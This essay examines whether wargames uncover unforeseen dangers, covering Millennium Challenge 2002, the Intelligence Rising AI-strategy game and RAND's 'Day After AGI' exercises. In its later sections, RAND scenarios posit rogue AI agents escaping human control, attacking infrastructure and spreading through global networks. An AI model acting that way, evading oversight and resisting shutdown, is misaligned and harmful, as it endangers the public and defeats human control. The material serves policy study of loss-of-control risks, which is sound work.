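Of the five cases, Millennium Challenge 2002 comes closest to a player doing something the designers hadn't planned for. US Joint Forces Command spent two years and $250 million on it, and 13,500 military personnel took part, in computer simulations and at live training sites. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a style of war that relied on speed and superior information. In the game, set in 2007, the American side (Blue) faced an unnamed Gulf power (Red) led by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, announced beforehand that this was free play and that Red could win.

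*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs the game from interviews with most of the senior officials and from the command's report. Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. The real US government had recently announced a doctrine of pre-emptive attack, so Van Riper decided to strike first. Red fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives made suicide attacks. Nineteen American ships sank, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper said the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

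Blue's commander was surprised, but the game's own materials had already described the danger. Van Riper's report on the exercise, the National Security Archive's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), reproduces part of an intelligence summary dated 15 July, before play began. The analysts had noticed Red's aircraft training over water and judged that Red was practising to hit a valuable American ship with missiles from the surface and the air at nearly the same time. Van Riper asks why Blue did not recognise what was coming.

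The elements of the attack were also familiar. In 2000, suicide bombers in a small boat had badly damaged an American destroyer, the USS *Cole*, in Yemen. According to leaked accounts of the game, Red's boats spent days making their movements look routine before they struck. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) calls this a version of a "classic strategy", which the Soviet Union used in 1968 when it turned a military exercise into the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

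Van Riper may still have found a new pathway. Blue had announced a deadline, Red could expect an attack based on Blue's doctrine, and Blue's fleet was already within range. This gave a weaker opponent both a reason and an opportunity to strike first. The idea that fear of attack can provoke one is old, but this combination suggests a specific precaution, keeping the fleet out of reach until the ultimatum has expired. However, the designers had helped create the opportunity by moving Blue's ships into the Gulf before play began and not letting Red attack them on the way.

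The losses are in dispute. According to Van Riper's report, a retired naval officer who assessed the missile hits counted major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The exercise's controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper says they reached that number by working backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to carry on. He also reports that a fault in the simulation prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval officer corrected for it, he removed one cruiser from his list.

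A sceptical blog post, Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), describes worse faults. In one account, which the post attributes to generals who took part, the operators had switched off the model of the fleet's defences because it kept shooting at airliners. The simulation had also moved the ships much closer to shore than they would be in a war, to match the real ships in the live exercise. The blogger admits that he can't tell which account is true and that the official report doesn't mention these faults. If he is even partly right, the result is very weak evidence of how many ships such an attack would sink, though the plan for the attack would still be worth examining.

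Kernan ordered the controllers to refloat the fleet because real troops were waiting to rehearse a landing and were available for only 36 hours. At a Pentagon briefing that September, he argued that no exercise with limited time and live troops can leave the opposing side unconstrained (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Refloating the ships did not erase what Red had already done, but the constraints that followed did more damage to the exercise because they prevented Red from trying anything else.

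From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's chief of staff. The controllers forbade Red to shoot at American transport aircraft, refused its requests to use chemical weapons, and made it place its air defences in the open. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, they told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Joint Forces Command later admitted, in a passage Zenko quotes, that it had limited free play "to the point where the end state was scripted". Blue's eventual victory is therefore not evidence that its methods worked.

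Some of Red's ideas got little attention. Red's allies carried out 13 successful terrorist attacks in the region, but the controllers mostly failed to work out the consequences, and Van Riper saw no sign that Blue had noticed. Red also sent its most sensitive messages by courier. The controllers assumed that once Blue had bombed Red's other communications, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. They dropped that assumption only after Red's staff briefed them in detail. Using couriers was a sensible tactic and already a known one, since the Taliban had recently used them in Afghanistan, but the controllers at first gave Red no credit for it.

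The game's clearest effect was on General B. B. Bell, who led Blue, the losing side. He told Zenko that the game was a "watershed 'eureka' moment", and he estimates that he later set up at least 20 teams to play the enemy in his own commands.

### Which games people remember

Five famous games cannot show how often wargames find unforeseen dangers. Suppose a navy runs 500 games and the report on each one warns of ten dangers. If one warning in a hundred comes true by luck, the navy will have fifty apparent successes. Few people will write about the other 4,950 warnings or the games in which little happened.

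Fame also affects which documents become available. Van Riper's report reached the public because Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, read a 2002 newspaper article in which Van Riper complained about the game. Jones requested the report in 2013, and the Pentagon took eleven years and a review by five agencies to release part of it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). If Van Riper had kept quiet, Jones would probably not have known what to ask for. Even for the SIGMA games, the Hoover Institution's *Sigma I-64 Presidential Library Box 30 Withdrawal Sheets* list documents that archivists have removed from the open files.

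Secrecy can hide successes as well as failures. In 2002 the U.S. Naval Institute doubted that the details of Millennium Challenge would ever be made public, and thought they shouldn't be if the military was saving some of the new weapons and tactics as surprises for a real war. If a game exposed a weakness nobody had known about, the government would have even more reason to keep the report secret. The true rate of discovery could therefore be lower or higher than the famous cases suggest.

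A fair estimate would need to include every game that one organisation ran over several years, even the dull ones. Researchers would have to record each warning before checking what happened next, then count false alarms and missed dangers as well as successes. The Newport games might come closest to allowing this, but some of their records are missing. The speaker at the Hoover Institution found others in the files of the navy's war planners, hundreds of miles from the college where the games were played.

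## What has Intelligence Rising turned up in 43 games?

Unlike the famous military games, Intelligence Rising has been run many times under nearly the same rules. Its makers ran 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024 and published what they had learned in the journal *Futures* in 2025. Their conclusions include no clearly new hazard, but they may include a new pathway, in which one country attacks another because the other's AI is about to succeed. They also describe what players do when offered the chance to hold back. Many of the other conclusions follow closely from the game's rules.

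### From free-form play to four fixed teams

In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, tried out a role-play about AI strategy. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed it over the next two years. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. To keep the game varied but plausible, the organisers suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had a 10% chance of happening.

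These early games covered a wide range of topics. One ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a mostly contented public living on a universal basic income, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. Avin and colleagues list 21 topics that came up in at least one free-form game, including religion, new social movements and social robots. But they found it difficult to see patterns because the games had so little in common.

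At a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019, the makers gave the game a structure with four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. In the earlier free-form games they had tried other teams and noticed that players who could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it directly had few useful actions and rarely changed the outcome. Leaving those players out made the sessions easier to compare. It also removed the people most likely to bring up a religious revival or a protest movement, and neither subject appears among the twelve patterns the facilitators later reported.

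The game moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in-person sessions resumed in 2022. The core rules changed little over the 43 games. The facilitators noticed that players in the same room tended to be more creative, because teammates argued and came up with ideas that were harder to reach over video. Their findings don't separate online from in-person games, so the study can't show whether the in-person games also revealed different dangers.

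### One turn, step by step

The following turn is invented but follows the game's rules. The teams are the American and Chinese governments, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Each turn represents two years.

The teams begin by negotiating. The American government asks Alphabet to share its safety research, and Alphabet wants lighter regulation in return. Each team then chooses two policy actions and describes them in its own words. The American team offers more visas to AI researchers and secretly orders a cyber operation against Tencent. The game's designers limited teams to two actions to make players prioritize.

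Next, the teams divide their research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team must make before it can attempt others. The tree has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world, and one for AI that learns by acting in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build what the makers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Alphabet puts most of its capacity into the language lane, and Tencent secretly does the same.

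Each team commits to its actions without seeing the others' choices, and the facilitator resolves all the actions at once. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power. To resolve the American cyber operation, the facilitator considers the two sides' cyber power and rolls dice. If it succeeds, the American team learns privately what Tencent is working on. Dice can also decide the outcome of research. In the version Avin and colleagues described in 2020, a team rolled one die for each unit of AI "talent" it had assigned to a project.

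Alphabet's research produces a new product with a "concern", a harmful side effect that the designers wrote in advance. If no team deals with it, the global stability score may fall. The score starts at 7 out of 10, and in an example the facilitators give, it drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. After every second turn the United States holds a presidential election, which the facilitator also settles with dice.

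When a team deploys radically transformative AI, another roll decides whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy, each of them rolls, and a single failure leads to a bad ending. The facilitators typically require a roll even if all the countries have kept to a careful agreement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that everyone should find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to dice. They may be right about the real world, but the game's outcome depends on dice because of a rule they wrote.

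### The players and the records

A session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, so the 43 sessions add up to almost 200 hours. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are very worried about AI risk. Most of the others had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. Universities hosted seven of these sessions as part of their courses, think tanks and charities another seven, AI companies four and insurers two. The makers list no government department as a host, though the three groups they label "other" may include one. Intelligence Rising therefore offers little of what can be learned from watching real officials discover gaps in their knowledge.

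In at least 39 of the 43 games, some of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The facilitators think this made the play more realistic, and it probably did. It also means many players probably shared the designers' blind spots.

The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking how strongly eleven themes had featured, but they did so for 17 games. For the other 26 they relied on memory, helped in some cases by a report they had written for the client. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, then led an exercise to collect what the three main facilitators had learned. Each wrote a list of answers alone, and then they sorted all the answers into groups together.

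The facilitators wrote their lists separately, which was a sensible precaution, but they had been exchanging lessons for years. They had also designed the game and were writing the paper. They acknowledge this and say they were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". Because they had so few forms to count from, they mostly describe frequency in phrases such as "quite a few games" and "usually".

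The exercise was also a poor way to look for new hazards. Saeri asked the facilitators what policymakers needed to know, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how their own views had changed. None of these questions was about whether a player had ever thought of a danger new to the facilitators. Such an idea might come up in only one of the 43 games, and anybody looking for recurring behaviour would pass over it. The form had a similar bias. The paper names some of the form's themes, including agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for talent, and all of these reappear among the recurring patterns. The best place to look for a player's wholly new idea would be the forms' descriptions of events, which the paper doesn't reproduce.

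### Twelve patterns and the rules behind them

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report twelve patterns and list the relevant game mechanic (a rule or component) next to most of them. This lets readers check how much of these findings the designers built into the game. The table below condenses their list.

| Recurring pattern | Mechanics that the facilitators list |
|---|---|
| Espionage and cyber attacks | Power scores, secret actions, cyber weapons on the technology tree |
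| Several teams reach the final technology together | Victory conditions, research progress, safety roll |
| Companies race each other | Research capacity and progress, victory conditions |
| The side that is behind attacks the leader | Victory conditions, power scores |
| Teams form national blocs | The choice of teams, rulings on mergers |
| Taiwan matters but rarely decides the game | Hard power, computing resources |
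| Cooperation is hard | Optional check on whether teams break agreements |
| Governments react late | Prewritten concerns, technology tree, stability score |
| Elections disrupt American strategy | Election roll |
| Companies and the US government argue over autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons on the technology tree |
| Teams collect talent, data and chips | Research capacity |
| Supply disruptions slow AI without stopping it | Free-form actions that reduce research capacity |

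A game rule may force players to do something, tempt them to do it, or merely allow it. A pattern is informative about people only if players could have behaved differently under the same rules. Some of the twelve patterns clearly fail this test. For example, teams with more research capacity advance faster, so players predictably tried to get more of it. Five others need a closer look.

**Governments react late.** The facilitators write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments, unless governments acted early. Each government also has only two policy actions a turn, so if three concerns arrive together it may have to neglect one. Players could still have used their actions to prepare, but they seldom did. Some went on worrying about misinformation and data rules while companies were pursuing large-scale automation of jobs. The delay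 therefore reflects the players' choices as well as the game's design, though two or three people playing for an afternoon are a poor substitute for a ministry. In 2023 the makers added a "policy tree" based on published research into how governments could regulate advanced AI. If government teams still fell behind with this help, a lack of ideas would be a less likely explanation, but the study excludes the games that used it.

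**Elections disrupt American strategy.** The game holds a US election every two turns, so the American team was always likely to spend some of its actions on winning them. The facilitators also claim that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damages trust between countries and tends to end badly for the world. The rules didn't force this result, since a player acting as the new president was free to honour the old agreements. But the facilitators noticed that even American players were bad at switching from one party's president to the other's, so the pattern may mostly reflect what these players thought of Republicans. The facilitators found China more consistent and predictable than the United States. They don't link this to a game mechanic, but they describe no roll that could replace China's leader, so the Chinese team started with an advantage in consistency.

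**Espionage and cyber attacks.** Players often used espionage in the later games, but the rules encouraged it. Every team has a cyber-power score, the technology tree offers autonomous cyber weapons, and secret actions let players spy without the other teams knowing. A team that never spied would waste one of its few resources. The frequent spying is therefore weak evidence of how often real governments and companies would steal from each other. However, espionage had already come up in the free-form games, before the makers had written any of these rules, so players don't need a cyber score to think of it. The makers may well have added the score because of what they had seen in those games.

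**Teams form national blocs.** The rules didn't require the Chinese government and the Chinese company to cooperate, and the facilitators introduced them as separate teams. The players still spent most of their turns planning together at the same table. Because they chose to do this, the pattern is informative, but mainly about how people from Europe and the United States imagine China. The facilitators say that many players were more comfortable in Western roles, and that it isn't clear whether confident portrayals were accurate. Levine's complaint about "ersatz people" fully applies here. The facilitators also reported that nationalisation was harder in the United States than in China, but their own adjudication contributed to this difference. When the American government tried to nationalise a company, they made it pass an extra check to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge.

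**Teams break their agreements.** This finding comes closest to a fair test. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to build the final technology together, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. All were free to comply, but usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. The facilitator also indicated how easy cheating would be, based on how much work the teams had put into verification, so players had some reason to take their answer seriously. But the question itself suggests cheating to the players. The result would be more convincing if teams had to think of cheating themselves and use one of their two actions on it.

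### Behaviour that the rules didn't dictate

In four years of games, no team delayed deploying the final technology because of an imminent safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. This is one of the most informative results in the study, because many of the players already knew the arguments about AI safety, and at least one team campaigned for safety in almost every game. The result also doesn't depend much on the missing forms, since the facilitators would probably remember a team that had refused to deploy.

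Several features of the game nevertheless pushed players towards deployment. The victory conditions rewarded it, and after four hours of play, people want to know how the story ends. Two or more teams also often reached the final technology on the last turn, so a team that waited might see a rival deploy anyway and have no later turn in which to benefit from waiting.

Some teams did pause development before reaching the most advanced AI. The facilitators report that these games frequently had better outcomes, though they think such caution is perhaps less realistic. Some players were therefore willing to wait while there was still time left in the game, although none would wait once the technology was ready.

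By the grades used here, this is a change of emphasis, because the risk was on record before the first structured game. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* in 2018, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite it when they discuss how racing leads people to neglect shared dangers. The games add a reason to doubt that knowing about the risk is enough to restrain people.

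Attacks by teams that had fallen behind are the best candidate for a new pathway. In quite a few games, a government and its allied company realised that a rival was about to deploy radically transformative AI and launched a cyber or military attack to prevent it. The facilitators explain that without a treaty about what happens after deployment, the losing side could see it as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking.

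Making the AI safe did not remove this motive. The facilitators frequently saw strong safety work undone because a state that was behind started a conflict to stop its rival's values and power from becoming permanent. Such a state might even fear a safe system more than an unsafe one, since a safe system would do what its owner wanted. The facilitators concluded that the leading powers need to agree, before anyone deploys, to guarantee each other's independence. Warnings about unsafe AI or about racing in general would not obviously lead anyone to negotiate such a guarantee, so the finding seems to require a separate precaution.

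The facilitators didn't check earlier publications to see whether the pathway was new. They say experts in international relations would expect many of the patterns in the games, and the idea that a declining power may attack a rising one before it is too late is very old.

The rules also made an attack tempting. The facilitators describe the game as implicitly zero-sum (one team's gain is another's loss), and a team about to lose on the last turn has little reason to save its cyber or military power. But players didn't always attack. In some games nobody responded to a sudden change in the race, and both sides went on to roll for safety. The facilitators also write that military conflict never improves the ending, but this is weaker evidence than the attacks themselves because it partly reflects their own rulings on what a war does to data centres, researchers and safety work.

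Players also frequently objected to a future in which one company becomes so rich that it can decide what happens to everyone else. The facilitators considered such a future plausible and point to the East India Company, the British trading company that gained enormous power in the eighteenth century. They admit that the players may have understood markets better than they did, but suspect that the players failed to imagine how this could happen.

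If the players were right, they usefully corrected the facilitators. If they were wrong, the games show a danger that this kind of player tends to overlook, and more sessions with similar people won't help much. The players didn't discover a hazard in either case, since the facilitators already had it in mind. But the objections show that the facilitators could not lead the players to any conclusion they chose.

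Some less prominent observations might be worth following up. In some games, governments took strong action on AI safety early and then turned to other things, as if they had dealt with the problem. The limit of two actions a turn encourages this, but real governments also have limited attention. A regulator could guard against this neglect by securing several years of funding at the start. The facilitators also noticed that a build-up of cyber power could be more destabilising than a build-up of armies, perhaps because it is easier to hide. And when the American government formed partnerships with AI companies, the companies often kept the final decision about deployment while the government provided military protection, which would leave the state defending a decision it had not made.

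In at least one case, a player changed the designers' model by asking for a separate way to represent computing resources, which the designers then built. Avin and colleagues had already listed the hardware supply chain among the topics of the free-form games, but the player persuaded the designers to give it more weight. In around a third of the most recent games, computing resources were the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If those games used the new mechanic, it may have contributed to that result.

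### What the game left out, and what it got right by accident

The facilitators acknowledge that they missed some developments. They built the game around big companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but small start-ups led the development of the most innovative AI. In the game, start-ups appeared only as occasional outside shocks. The facilitators had chosen Microsoft largely because it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so they represented the most important start-up through its investor. They also mention the rise of companies that promote open models, such as Meta and the French firm Mistral AI, and Sam Altman's growing role at OpenAI. They did not specifically anticipate the release of ChatGPT, though they had expected AI products in general to become very popular.

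Players could describe any policy action they liked, so a team could have published its models for anyone to use. But nobody was playing a company whose business depended on doing so, and open models do not feature in any of the twelve patterns. The designers had narrowed the list of teams after noticing that players without advanced research capacity didn't matter much, but the designers themselves set each team's starting capacity. By March 2025, teams could play companies such as OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Axios. The designers had learned from the news that start-ups were important, and then added them to the game.

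The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately made AI advance faster in the game's technology tree than their own median estimates, so that players would leave thinking progress might be quicker than they had expected. There was also a practical reason: if the final technology arrived within a few turns, the world around it would still look familiar. In 2024, the designers wrote that "to our chagrin" the exaggerated speed had been more accurate than their real estimates.

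This was a success for the game as a lesson, since players who trusted the tree got a more accurate picture of the next few years than its designers had. The designers had set the speed of progress before play began, and the players' decisions did not test it, so this was not a discovery made through play. It suggests that designers should sometimes run a game on assumptions they think are too extreme, although the same exaggeration would have misled players if progress had been slow.

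### What the players took away

The facilitators believe that playing changed people's minds. In the first turns, especially in the years before ChatGPT, players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. By the end of the game they were usually more concerned about catastrophe. Such a change can be valuable, but it is hard to interpret. The technology tree presents more powerful and more dangerous AI as the game goes on, so players would have to talk about catastrophe in the later turns even if their own opinions hadn't changed.

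Surveys before and after play, and again some weeks later, could separate the two. The facilitators say they can report only impressions of players' beliefs. In the 2024 preprint of their study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed a more rigorous evaluation, using surveys and interviews, as forthcoming from Lara Mani, who had helped develop the game, and the three facilitators. That evaluation, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Immersive Scenario Role-Play to Explore Possible Futures in Artificial Intelligence*, was still forthcoming when the journal version of the study appeared in February 2025. The evaluation may show how far players' views moved, but a survey of attitudes would not by itself show whether their new views were correct.

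A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over the game in 2024. The team had been adding facilitators since 2023, which should make it easier to tell players' habits from those of three particular umpires. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that he would like to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration, to help them realise that "there has to be some sort of coordination or cooperation" in developing AI. That is a reasonable purpose for a teaching game, but if officials played it and came out in favour of cooperation, they would have reached the conclusion he already hoped they would reach.

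## What have RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises turned up?

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises begin with a crisis that the designers chose in advance, and players learn in the first few minutes that the president wants their advice on it. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, crises develop from the teams' own decisions. RAND's format leaves little room for discovering a new hazard, and none of the findings that RAND highlights is clearly one. The players have mostly found problems with the response to the crisis. Two of these problems may be new pathways, one from a rogue AI to a confrontation with China and the other from better software security to a cyber attack.

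### Two hours and two turns

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how a session works. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in an emergency. The facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend what the president should do.

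In the second turn, the expert reports what has happened since, usually that the situation has got worse, and the group discusses it again. The facilitator then asks the players to judge their first response with hindsight. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what could have prevented it. Nobody has to prepare, and the exercise takes two hours.

The designers write both turns before the exercise begins. If a committee orders every data centre in the country to disconnect in the first turn, the players will still read in the second briefing that the AI has spread. Because the players' decisions don't change what happens next, these are tabletop exercises in the sense used here, though RAND often calls them games. The players are also all on the same side, and the designers script the actions of China, the AI companies and the AI itself, so the exercises lack the two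 separate centres of decision that Schelling thought a game needed.

A notetaker sorts the discussion into key issues, capabilities and playbooks. A key issue is a question the group's decision depends on, such as who launched an attack. A capability is something the players wish the government could do, and a playbook is a plan they wish it had already written. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs. This method is more systematic than the record-keeping for Intelligence Rising, but it has no category for dangers that nobody expected.

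The notetakers also record needs that a discussion only implies, so the results partly reflect RAND's own judgement. For example, when players in Robot Insurgency asked which machines they could shut down separately, Smith and colleagues inferred a possible need for built-in shutdown switches and manual backups.

### A method from the 1990s

RAND developed the format to study the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises with more than 200 participants, including officials, military officers, congressional staff and journalists. The scenarios were set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia, and in each one somebody used nuclear weapons. The exercises were meant to survey how people in Washington thought about the problem and which policies they might consider.

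Every scenario in these exercises assumed that nuclear weapons would spread, so participants could not discover that possibility by playing. But many participants argued that a large nuclear arsenal no longer made the United States safer on balance, partly because US conventional forces had done so well in the 1991 Gulf War. Millot and colleagues call this a new thesis. The US Air Force, which sponsored the exercises, therefore learned something about opinion in Washington that was not in the scenarios.

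In 1995 RAND used the method to study attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs of a scenario in which Iran and the United States fight over a threat to Saudi Arabia. It concludes that the United States might not know when a network attack was under way, who was carrying it out, or how. Thirty years later, the first takeaway from Robot Insurgency was that the government needs to identify an attacker quickly.

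One recommendation from 1995 shows how an exercise's findings can include ideas that its designers supplied. The organisers introduced the concept of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a basic set of systems and rules that would keep the country running during a severe attack. Participants liked it but weren't sure how to achieve it, and Molander and colleagues then recommended studying whether it was feasible. They say that the idea came from the exercise materials. If they had reported only that participants supported it, readers might have assumed that the participants had thought of it.

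### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, players learn that someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The government doesn't know who is responsible.

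The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents, acting without human control, carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and have begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

The four groups were very different, as the numbers in the report show.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
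|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Analysts made up 33 of the 50 players, and the fourth group was the only one in which everyone had government experience. Comparing that group with the third, in which nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, could have shown whether officials notice things that researchers miss. But Smith and colleagues report only how many groups raised a point, not which ones, so readers can't make the comparison.

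The main finding is that the right response depends on who attacked. If China was responsible, the players said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should respond forcefully enough to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

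The sharpest conflict is between the response to China and the other two responses, which both need Chinese help. If the committee blames China for something a rogue AI did, it will prepare to fight the country whose help it needs while the AI continues to spread. This is one of the two candidates for a new pathway, and it seems to require a separate precaution. In all four runs, players wanted a private channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI, and they thought the two governments should set it up before any crisis.

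The designers did much to produce this result. They withheld the attacker's identity, suggested that foreign states might be involved, and listed how to respond to that uncertainty first among the decisions for the opening turn. Players who said that identifying the attacker was important were therefore nearly repeating the premise. The designers' question did not tell them that the responses would conflict, although RAND had already considered a similar conflict. In RAND's 2025 interview *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security*, RAND vice president Jim Mitre said that a moratorium on AI development might stop a rogue AI from escaping but could also let China race ahead. The players' version is more specific because it concerns a mistake that officials might make in the first week of a crisis. Smith and colleagues don't claim that it is new.

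The players also identified measures worth taking whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Identifying the attacker quickly therefore matters most for diplomacy and military force, and somewhat less for the first emergency measures.

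### Discovery in the response

Robot Insurgency's designers wrote the AI agents' escape from human control into the second turn, so no run of the game could have revealed that such an escape might happen. They say they chose to "lean into" loss of control because people regularly discuss it as a major risk. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Mitre and Joel Predd, a co-author of the Robot Insurgency report, had also written a paper on five national security problems that AGI would pose, including a rogue AI.

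Even so, players can learn something new by responding to a danger they already know about. They may find that a plan won't work, that nobody has the information it requires, or that the remedy will cause harm of its own. That harm is also a hazard, so an exercise that assumes one danger could in principle reveal another.

The most telling example in Robot Insurgency is a communications problem that only one of the four groups seems to have noticed. After learning about the rogue AI, all four recommended measures that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Players in one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications network, which meant the groups might not be able to trust the network they planned to use. The designers' premise made this problem likely, but a player still had to notice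 it.

Two groups discussed what ordinary people might do. Some players thought the government might have to ask civilians to help, even by destroying machines the AI could control. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached agreement. This danger comes from the public rather than the AI, and a practical precaution would be to decide beforehand what to tell people about the machines in their homes and workplaces.

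All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable systems, and all four questioned whether the United States could do it on a large scale. The players also didn't know which infrastructure to protect first, so they started from the government's standard list of critical sectors. The scenario had already raised the possibility of a shutdown, so the players didn't think of it unprompted. But the eleven people in the fourth group had all worked in government, so their doubts are at least a lead about what the real government can do, which RAND could follow up by asking the responsible agencies.

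Players in 1995 were much less interested in this remedy. Molander and colleagues report a broad consensus that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some participants doubted that it was even possible in a crisis. The scenario may explain the difference, since self-spreading software gives people a better reason to disconnect things than an attack by Iran does. The difference still suggests that a list of desired capabilities should come with an argument about whether they would work.

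Other findings are harder to separate from the script. For example, players said they needed to understand a rogue AI's motives and psychology, but the designers had made the AI in the exercise silent and mysterious. If the script had listed the AI's demands, players would probably have asked for negotiators.

In every run, at least some players wanted a plan to keep developing AI during the attack, because they expected to need AI systems to defend against it. With another hour, they might have asked whether it would be safe to develop new AI on networks that the rogue agents could already have entered. A two-hour exercise works well for collecting ideas like this but leaves little time to look for the dangers they create.

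### From four runs to dozens

RAND has since applied the format to many other crises and now combines the results of several scenarios in larger reports. Its synthesis on loss of control covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one set in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula.

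The Cyber Surprise exercise produced the second candidate for a new pathway. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises six sessions from 2025. In the scenario, China develops an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws, and American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks as the flaws disappear. Cyber attacks then hit American industries and Taiwan. The evidence points towards China, but the attacker could also be an AI that its operators no longer control, or somebody else taking advantage of the confusion.

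Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it", and they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power more than a temporary setback. Repairing software is normally defensive and welcome, but in this scenario it gave the other side a reason to attack quickly. A general warning about cyber war would not lead a government to consider how its rivals will react when it repairs its own networks.

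The designers wrote the loss of access into the scenario, so they may well have expected it to provoke the players. If so, they learned how readily people would react, much as Schelling's artist learns from other people how hard it is to find the hidden face. In Intelligence Rising, too, teams that were falling behind often attacked the leader. RAND's players, unlike those teams, had no victory conditions, so the rules are less likely to explain their aggression. But they only had to recommend an attack, and nobody at the table could retaliate. Later attacks in the scenario also gave them reasons for hostility besides the lost access.

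*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants in total, that used a scenario about biological weapons. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, and it causes a pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether AI is a "game changer" for biological threats or only makes existing ones worse. They also debated whether to restrict the models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

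The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Asking for this in a pandemic is unsurprising, but ranking it first is more informative. Although AI had caused the crisis, they put first a measure that has little to do with AI, since surveillance would also help against a natural virus or one that scientists had made without AI.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games that RAND held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs a propaganda campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND reports that players found the propaganda succeeded because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not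 because it was convincing.

That explanation may be right, but these games can't test it. The designers had decided that the propaganda would exploit existing grievances and that it would work. The players acted as senior officials, not as the citizens who believed it. An experiment that showed the same propaganda to people with different levels of trust would be a much better test.

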